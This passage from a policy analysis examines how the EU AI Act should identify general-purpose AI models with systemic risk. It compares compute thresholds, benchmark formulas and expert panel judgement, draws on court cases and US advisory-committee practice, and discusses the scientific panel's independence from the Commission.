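The Act does not specify which aim comes first. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the class is to stay small, because more companies can then afford very large training runs.

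Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because of how many models it would otherwise cover. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The study's forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which mostly shows how uncertain the number was. Still, if there were 200, the AI Office's safety unit of about 40 people would have five models for each official. Erben and colleagues suggested using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review every six months that draws on technical experts. They admitted that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

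Limited staff is a weaker argument for a higher threshold than it seems, because the extra duties bind a company whether or not an official examines its model. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP would lose the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Its developer would then have those duties only if the model had such capabilities anyway or the Commission designated it. The change would therefore reduce the AI Office's workload partly by reducing what companies have to do.

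A higher threshold would also leave more to the scientific panel. Tern, at 8.64 x 10^24 FLOP, needs a designation under either threshold, but with a threshold of 10^26, every dangerous model between the two would need one too. If the Commission raised the threshold without strengthening the alert procedure, it would be relying on the panel's 31 busy members to identify dangerous models that the lower threshold would have covered.

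By early 2026, the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note seen by MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens more models were about to pass the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December. The panel's first areas of work, as the European Commission described them in November, do not include the threshold either, although a review is the kind of question the panel could help with.

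A delegated act also takes time. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. Training compute roughly doubles every six months, but if the threshold were reviewed that often, the Commission might have to start on the next figure before the last one took effect. A formula would avoid this, for example one that always sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues considered that option but worried that leading companies could change the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

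### Measuring capability directly

If capability is what matters, a regulator could instead test for it directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out how. Marius Hobbhahn has since joined the scientific panel.

Their method combines several benchmarks into one score. They ran 33 models on four of them: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A statistical technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ overall. With each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was:

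score = 2.60 x MMLU-Pro + 3.27 x GPQA-diamond + 2.30 x MATH + 1.98 x HumanEval - 5.25

A model counts as high-impact if it scores at least as well as a reference model that the regulator picks. In the example, the reference is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 0.99. The ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues dropped one of the benchmarks or added random errors to the results, so the method seems to measure something general.

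The choice of reference model matters much more. Of the 33 models, 9 are in the class if the reference is GPT-4o, but only 2 are if it is o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model of the same year. The formula does not determine the reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator. The regulator would then exercise the same kind of judgement as in a designation, but once for all models instead of separately for each.

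To save money, the study proposes testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is excluded without running the harder tests. The next stage excludes models that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond "and" 45% on MATH, which could mean failing either test or failing both. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 35.9% and 45.2%, so it would be excluded under the first reading but go on to the final stage under the second. A regulator would have to fix this sort of wording before companies could dispute it.

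The study calls its example a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was among the best at reasoning in early 2025, came third from last because it kept reaching its text limit before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a better mathematics result than o1-preview. That result is almost certainly an error or one of the values that Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in statistically. An expert would notice both mistakes within minutes, but a rule that applied the formula automatically would not have designated DeepSeek-R1 as high-impact.

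Companies could also score badly on purpose. The study's main answer is that a low score would embarrass a developer in front of its customers, but this is less of a deterrent for a company that doesn't use those benchmarks to market its model. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The study suggested in 2025 that the best models might already be close to the maximum on HumanEval, and it proposed that an expert group help renew the set of benchmarks every six months. A capability test therefore needs at least as much expert attention as a compute threshold.

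### Filters, users and companies

Most people in this debate want to combine a compute threshold with expert judgement, usually by using compute as a first filter and having experts review the models on both sides of it. In an invented example, 100 new models appear in a year, 10 of them pose a systemic risk, and the AI Office can evaluate 20. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches 60 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. If the Office picked 20 of the 60 at random, it would on average evaluate 3 dangerous models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches 15 models, 7 of them dangerous. The Office can evaluate all 15 and use the remaining 5 places for smaller models that worry the panel. Even if only one of those five is dangerous, the Office has evaluated 8 dangerous models. Real officials would not choose at random, but the example shows why a filter and a panel can work better together than either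 does alone.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives capability tests a smaller role. It favours compute as the trigger because tests cannot find dangers that nobody thought to test for, and it would use test results to decide when to move the threshold. This fits the European system fairly well. Twice a year, the panel could tell the Commission which models below the threshold had performed unexpectedly well on tests, and several such cases would be a reason to lower it.

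Compute and capability are poor measures of how many people a model affects. Röttger and colleagues considered risks that grow with use, such as biases in a model's answers. If a mediocre model with 50 million users steers 1% of them towards worse medical advice, it affects 500,000 people, while a better model with a thousand users would affect ten at the same rate. Annex XIII lets the Commission take the number of users into account. But user numbers are available only after release, so they are much more useful for a later check than for an early warning.

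A regulator could also put the duties on companies instead of models. A developer that spends billions on AI research would have to manage its risks across everything it builds, including models it never releases. This would avoid arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one and which training run to count. But it would miss a small company that did something dangerous with little money, such as Tern's developer, which has a turnover of 200 million euros. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Act, whose duties attach to particular models.

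### California and South Korea

California uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Officials cannot add a model that falls below the compute threshold, however dangerous it looks, so Tern would not be covered.

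To keep the law's definitions current, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. It must consult academics, industry and others, and aim for definitions that are simple, that a company can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Erben and colleagues find nearly the same virtues in compute, so a definition based on expert judgement would start at a disadvantage. The legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends.

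*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts convened by the state's governor, informed SB 53. It accepted that thresholds are imperfect, because most risks increase gradually while a threshold divides companies sharply into two groups, and because a threshold favours whatever is easy to measure. SB 53 slightly reduces the first problem by using two thresholds instead of one.

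South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses "high-impact" in a different sense, for AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, hiring, loans and drinking water. A hospital's diagnostic system can be high-impact with a millionth of the compute of a leading chatbot. The law also imposes safety duties on very large systems, and for these it relies on training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the implementing decree.

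Korean companies must assess for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the science minister to confirm it. The minister must answer and may set up an expert committee for advice. Experts are therefore involved only if a company asks for confirmation and the minister wants advice, whereas the European panel can flag a model even if its developer doesn't want it examined. The Korean procedure helps honest companies that are unsure whether their AI is high-impact, but it won't identify companies that choose not to ask.

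### Designations in court

No court has yet reviewed a designation under the AI Act, but the EU's General Court has reviewed designations under the Digital Services Act. That law puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Zalando, a German fashion retailer, in April 2023 based on the company's own figure of more than 83 million. Zalando argued that only people who saw goods from outside sellers should count, which would have put it below the threshold. The court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which of its users had seen those goods. Zalando said it would appeal. Amazon lost a similar case that November, after arguing that the user threshold itself was unlawful.

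These cases are encouraging for compute thresholds because the court accepted that lawmakers may presume a risk from size, and it let the company bear the consequences of its own missing data. But a numerical threshold does not prevent lawsuits, and Zalando fought for over two years about whom to count. The duties normally continue during such a case, but if a case about an AI model took as long, the model would be several generations old by the time of the judgment.

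The closest precedent for designation by judgement is in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies. In April 2024 the Commission designated iPadOS, the software on Apple's tablets, although it had too few end users to meet the law's threshold. The Commission had investigated for about eight months and relied on several kinds of evidence, including a number of business users eleven times the threshold and signs that customers found it hard to leave. A decision to designate Tern could likewise rest on its test results and business users, although its compute is below the threshold.

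EU judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made an obvious error, but they are strict about procedure. In 1991 the Court of Justice struck down a Commission decision that refused to let the Technical University of Munich import an electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had relied on a group of experts, and nothing showed that they knew the fields in which the university would use the instrument. The university had also had no chance to put its case to them. If the Commission designated Tern for its hacking ability on the advice of a rapporteur who studies disinformation, Tern's developer would surely cite this judgment. The Commission can protect itself by recording who assessed the model and what qualified them, and by giving the developer a hearing before the decision.

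A fixed test formula could also be challenged on its legal form. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the individual decisions rather than in a delegated act. Article 51 likewise provides for delegated acts on benchmarks and indicators. If the AI Office treated a score of 0.99 as the entry mark for the class without such an act, a company could argue that this was a new threshold in the wrong legal form. Case-by-case reasoning, with the score as one piece of evidence among several, would probably be safer.

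Companies may also argue that capability is not enough for designation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as requiring a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to present a systemic risk in the sense of Article 3. This requirement isn't explicit in Article 51, but Article 52 does let a provider show that its very capable model poses no such risk. If the courts adopted this reading, the Commission could not decide a contested case on a FLOP count or benchmark score alone, and would need somebody to explain how the model could cause harm.

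### Comparing the rules on real models

A record of which models each rule would have missed, and which it would have caught needlessly, would narrow this dispute considerably. The scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues collected in February 2025 make it possible to begin a small one. The compute figures for Llama come from Erben and colleagues, and those for the Qwen and DeepSeek models can be calculated from the parameter and token counts that the developers published.

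| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? | Benchmark score | At least level with GPT-4o (0.99)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 x 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 | No | -2.66 | No |

The compute threshold and the test disagree about the first three models. DeepSeek-V3 is the hardest case for the compute threshold, because it clearly beat GPT-4o with a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest case for the test, and both rules miss it. However, four models picked because they are interesting cannot show how often either rule fails. That would require a record of every notable model from a given period.

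It would also need a separate way to tell which models belonged in the class, because benchmark scores cannot be used to check a rule based on benchmark scores. Later evidence could help, such as thorough tests with good scaffolding or confirmed cases of misuse. A lack of incidents among models already in the class would be ambiguous, since the extra duties may have prevented them.

Expert judgement has no track record yet, because the Commission has not publicly designated any model. Asking the panel today how it would have judged DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 would not allow a fair comparison with the compute threshold and the benchmark formula, because the members know what happened next. The AI Office could instead send them a list of new models every quarter and ask each member to write down, before the main test results are in, which ones belong in the high-impact class. After a year or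 two, it could compare their answers with the results of the two rules and with what the models turned out to be capable of.

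## How free is a panel from the regulator it advises, and is its advice followed?

Expert judgement helps a regulator only if the experts are free to disagree and the regulator listens when they do. Most of the rules on the European panel's independence concern AI companies. But the Commission chose the panel's members, pays for some of their work and runs their secretariat, so a member with no ties to any developer could still have reasons not to annoy the Commission.

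### The Commission's hold on the panel

The table lists the main powers that the European Commission's implementing regulation gives the Commission, including the AI Office.

| Matter | Power | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Selects the experts and sets their number for each term | Public call, nationality rules, maximum of 60 |
| Renewal | Decides who serves another two years | No specific criteria |
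| Dismissal | Can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality | No other grounds, unless a member resigns |
| Chair and vice-chair | Appoints both | The panel recommends them by majority |
| Tasks | Assigns the rapporteur and contributors | Must consult the chair and the experts concerned |
| Rules of procedure | Proposes them through the secretariat, which must also agree to them | A majority of members must adopt them |

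The power to assign tasks probably matters most from day to day. Suppose two members could assess Tern's hacking ability equally well, and one of them has publicly called the AI Office timid. The Commission could pick the other without giving a reason, and outsiders would never know it had a choice. If the AI Office decides to act after an alert, the secretariat picks the three members who advise on the measures. It must consult the chair, but it doesn't have to include anyone who worked on the alert.

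The secretariat's say over the rules of procedure matters because those rules could let an alert pass if no member objects, keep members with conflicts of interest out of a vote, or require opinions to record dissent. The panel cannot adopt any of these rules without the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office has an interest in all of them, and it shares the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, which is also part of the Commission.

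No public evidence suggests that the Commission has used these powers to steer the panel. Some of the powers are hard to avoid, because somebody has to choose the members, and a panel that chose its own successors might end up with members who all think alike.

### What members can do without permission

Members can start work on an alert at any time, and the Commission has no power to stop the vote. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that members neither seek nor take instructions from anyone, which includes the Commission.

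The AI Office can still influence an opinion through the question it asks. The experts would have to answer no if asked whether Tern's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but yes if asked whether Tern finds software flaws about as well as the leading models. A reader of the first opinion would worry much less about Tern, even though nobody told the experts what to conclude in either case. The panel can answer the second question on its own initiative, but its members would not be paid for that work.

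Publishing the panel's advice gives members some protection, because a regulator will find it awkward to ignore public advice. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, but it also applies the exceptions for business secrets and for the EU's "strategic interests", which the regulation does not define. The AI Office therefore has a say in whether the public sees advice that criticises the AI Office. The regulation does not mention publishing a redacted version, though this would often solve the problem.

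It is unclear whether the duty covers alerts. The AI Act lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks, and the duty covers opinions given in carrying out those tasks, so there is a decent argument that it covers alerts too. The Commission could reply that an alert is neither an opinion nor a recommendation, and that the regulation deals with alerts in a separate chapter.

Members cannot easily fill the gap themselves. They have all signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. If a member told a newspaper that the AI Office had closed an alert about Tern, the Commission might treat this as a breach and dismiss her. A journalist could request the alert under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse such requests in order to protect commercial interests or a decision it has not yet taken.

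### The Pfizer judgment

EU law requires institutions to take scientific advice seriously. The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), from the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). It concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make livestock grow faster.

Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* how the dispute began. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed because bacteria in animals might become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. Doctors could then lose a whole class of related antibiotics. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. In July 1998 the committee replied that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that nobody could fully assess the risk without figures on how much resistance spreads from livestock. That December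 the Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed across the EU anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban.

At the hearing, the Council argued that the committee advised only the Commission, so nothing it said could influence the Council's position. The court rejected this argument but upheld the ban.

It held that an institution may depart from its scientific committee's conclusions, but must first check whether the committee's reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. If the institution still disagrees, it must give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. It can get a further opinion from the same committee, rely on other evidence that is at least as strong, or build on the parts of the opinion that it accepts. It does not have to ask for a second opinion.

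The Council had mostly built on the committee's own analysis. The committee shared the concern about resistance genes in animals, but wanted better figures before estimating the size of the risk. The Council thought waiting for them was too dangerous. The court accepted that the two had drawn different conclusions from the same data.

Segnana thinks the court was right, because scientists should not decide which uncertain risks a society should accept. He quotes the judgment: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, adds that careful scientists tend to report what the evidence makes certain or probable and leave out what is merely possible. An official who reads only their conclusion may therefore miss a good reason for caution.

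This could easily happen with AI. Suppose the panel tests Tern for two weeks and concludes there is no evidence that it helps a beginner make a dangerous virus, but notes on page 30 of its opinion that it had no laboratory trial to rely on. The Commission could accept the whole opinion and still want safeguards.

The court was also strict about what counts as scientific advice. When Denmark sent in a new study on live rats, the committee said only that the study contained no new information. The court did not accept this as a scientific opinion because the committee had given no reasons and had not followed its own rules of procedure. The questions that panel members contributed to the AI Office's requests in autumn 2026 would presumably not count either. The panel will need rules of procedure and reasoned opinions before it can expect the Commission to answer it on the same level.

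The committee's rules required its opinions to include a scientific explanation and all minority views. The Court of First Instance considered this essential because an authority could not properly decide what to do without it. The regulation on the AI panel does not mention minority views. If a vote went 33 to 27, the AI Office would learn much more from the 27 members' reasons than from the vote count.

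### How far the judgment protects an alert

Pfizer's case would fit almost exactly if the panel advised that Tern was not a high-impact model and the Commission designated it anyway. Tern's developer could then go to court and demand that the Commission give reasons as scientific as the panel's.

The judgment is much less useful in the opposite case. If 45 members vote for an alert about Tern and the AI Office closes it, Tern's developer will not complain. The panel has no obvious right to sue, its members have lost nothing personally, and a worried citizen would struggle to show that the decision concerns her individually. The AI Office arguably still has to examine the alert carefully and impartially, but that duty is weak if nobody can enforce it.

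The Commission could also argue that the court was describing a committee that answers an authority's questions, whereas the panel sends alerts on its own initiative. This argument seems weak, because the AI Act gives the panel the right to send alerts, and that right would mean little if the AI Office could ignore the panel's reasoning. But the Act does not expressly require reasons for closing an alert, and the court's rule on reasons developed from a case about a binding ban.

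A pesticide case shows what it takes to enforce such a duty against a lenient regulator. The Commission renewed the approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide, although the European Food Safety Authority had identified critical areas of concern. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, asked the Commission to review the renewal and went to court when it refused. According to the group's own account (PAN Europe, 2026), the General Court held that the Commission may depart from such concerns only if it has solid evidence that restrictions on use would make the product safe enough. The General Court thought the Commission had that evidence, but the Court of Justice disagreed and set the judgment aside in December 2025, according to the same account. The AI Act contains no comparable review procedure for campaign groups, so a group that objected to a closed alert would have trouble getting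 a court hearing.

The Commission can also lose in court when it follows scientific advice. A committee of the European Chemicals Agency advised it to classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen in some powder forms. In 2022 the General Court struck down the classification because the committee had not properly considered the particles' density when interpreting a decisive study. Altius' *Titanium dioxide* explains that the Commission made the same error by relying on the committee's opinion, and that the Court of Justice later confirmed the result. If the panel compared Tern's score in one harness with a rival's score in another, and the Commission designated Tern on that basis, a court could strike down the designation for a similar reason. The AI Office therefore needs staff who can find mistakes in the panel's work, even when the Office likes the conclusion.

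Paskalev also favours written reasons because they commit the authority for the future. If the AI Office closed the alert about Tern because "the model cannot complete an attack without human help", and somebody later showed that it could, the Office would be under pressure to reopen the case. If it had closed the alert without giving a reason, nobody could show that its reason no longer held. Paskalev admits that this works only if other people are watching and the authority suffers in some way when it goes back on its word. Reasons that only the panel can read would not meet these conditions well.

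### How often the FDA follows its committees

The European panel has published no advice, so no one can measure how often its advice is followed. The best figures come from the FDA, which is also free to disregard its advisory committees' votes.

Daval and colleagues (2023), in JAMA Health Forum, studied 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's decisions matched 88% of the votes the researchers could compare. It approved drugs after 97% of favourable votes, but also after 33% of unfavourable ones.

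Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the Milbank Quarterly, found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee. This is hard to reconcile with the later study, in which the agency seldom refused a drug that its advisers supported. Part of the difference may come from how long researchers follow each case, because the FDA can later approve a drug it first turned down. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

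A high rate of agreement also doesn't show that the advisers had much influence. The committee and the agency read the same trial results, and the agency's staff write a briefing for the committee before it meets. The two would often reach the same conclusion without speaking to each other.

Suppose a regulator and its panel consider 100 models, and before they talk they already agree about 90.

| What the regulator does in the other 10 cases | Final agreement |
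| --- | --- |
| Always keeps its own view | 90% |
| Gives way to the panel in 4 | 94% |
| Always gives way to the panel | 100% |

A panel with no influence would have a record of 90%, which looks excellent. To measure influence, researchers would need to know what the regulator thought before it heard from the panel.

Recorded disagreement can also understate a panel's influence. If a committee votes against a drug because the dose is too high, and the FDA approves it after the company lowers the dose, the agency may appear in the record to have overruled its advisers even though they changed the outcome. The same could happen with an alert if Tern's developer fixed the problem before the AI Office replied.

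A regulator's departure from advice is clearest when its committee was nearly unanimous. In November 2020, 11 FDA advisers voted on whether to accept the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, as primary evidence that it worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, using a route that relies on a biological marker instead of proof that patients do better. Three advisers resigned in protest. The disagreement was visible because the committee had met and voted in public.

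### When governments turn on their advisers

A government that dislikes its experts' advice can also replace the experts. In two American cases, the government said the change would make the advice more independent.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who take the agency's money are not independent of it. The argument has some merit, since an academic who wants her grant renewed may hesitate to criticise the body that awards it. But the rule mainly affected university researchers, and scientists employed by companies that the EPA regulates could still serve.

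In February 2020 a federal court in New York ruled against the policy. That April a federal appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had not properly explained why it was abandoning its earlier position, under which grant holders could serve. The EPA gave up the policy later that year, after it had shaped the committees for more than two years. As in Pfizer's case, the question was whether the authority had given adequate reasons, though here the authority lost. The courts did not have to decide whether grants make scientists biased.

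In March 2021 the next administration dismissed all the members of two of the EPA's main scientific committees and invited applications for the seats, saying it wanted to undo political interference. Even a government that means to repair a panel can weaken it this way, because its successor can do the same and cite the precedent.

The second case is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US government on who should get which vaccines. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest and a loss of public trust. He named eight replacements two days later. That December the new committee voted to end the recommendation that all newborns get a hepatitis B vaccine. Medical societies challenged the government's vaccine changes in court, and groups of states began issuing their own vaccine advice. A regulator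 that replaces its advisers may get the advice it wants, but fewer people may follow it.

These cases point to a problem with very strict rules on conflicts of interest. Almost every expert has some tie, so a broader rule makes it easier for a government to find grounds for removing the people it dislikes.

### Could it happen to the European panel?

On a plain reading of its own regulation, the Commission could not lawfully dismiss the whole panel as Kennedy did. Unwelcome advice is not a ground for dismissal, and the Commission would need a case against each of the 60 members. A dismissed member could also challenge the decision in court, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an institution decides against them.

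The weak point is the broad duty to declare interests, which extends to those of close relatives. Over two years, many honest people will forget to declare something, such as a spouse's small consultancy job. A Commission that wanted to remove a critic could look for such a lapse, though doing this to dozens of members at once would be hard.

If it removed someone, it would normally have to choose the replacement from the reserve list and try to preserve the balance of expertise and nationality. This makes appointing political allies harder, although the regulation allows a new call for candidates "where necessary".

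The Commission could replace the whole panel more simply by waiting until spring 2028, when all 60 terms end together, than by dismissing members. The regulation does not require it to renew anyone or to explain why it hasn't. Members who hope for a second term therefore have some reason to be careful not to displease the Commission in the months before. Staggering the terms so that half end each year would help a lot. So would requiring the Commission to give reasons when it turns down a member who wants to stay.

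The Commission could also try to introduce a rule like Pruitt's, banning EU grant holders, through the call for candidates. The Commission writes the call, and the regulation leaves the detailed selection criteria to it. Member states could block the ban if the Commission tried to add it to the regulation itself, but if it were in the call, rejected applicants would have to argue that it conflicts with the regulation's emphasis on expertise. Such a ban would do great damage in Europe, where many university laboratories depend on EU research money.

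### Publishing alerts with the replies

The Commission could settle much of this without changing any law, by publishing each alert with a reasoned reply from the AI Office. The reply would have to address the panel's evidence at the same scientific level, as the court required of the Council. If an alert described a flaw that criminals could use, the Commission could delay publication until the developer had fixed it, or publish a version without the technical details.

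To judge whether the AI Office follows the panel's advice, readers would need to see what the panel asked for, what the Office did and when, and whether the reasons for any refusal still looked sound a year later. They would learn little from a count of alerts accepted and closed. The Office might close seven alerts out of ten because the panel had used poor tests, and later evidence might prove the Office right. Or it might act on all ten, but only by sending each company a letter.

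For opinions that the AI Office requests, it could also record its provisional view before reading the panel's answer, and publish both afterwards. Readers could learn more about the panel's influence from a few cases in which the two initially differed than from many in which they already agreed.
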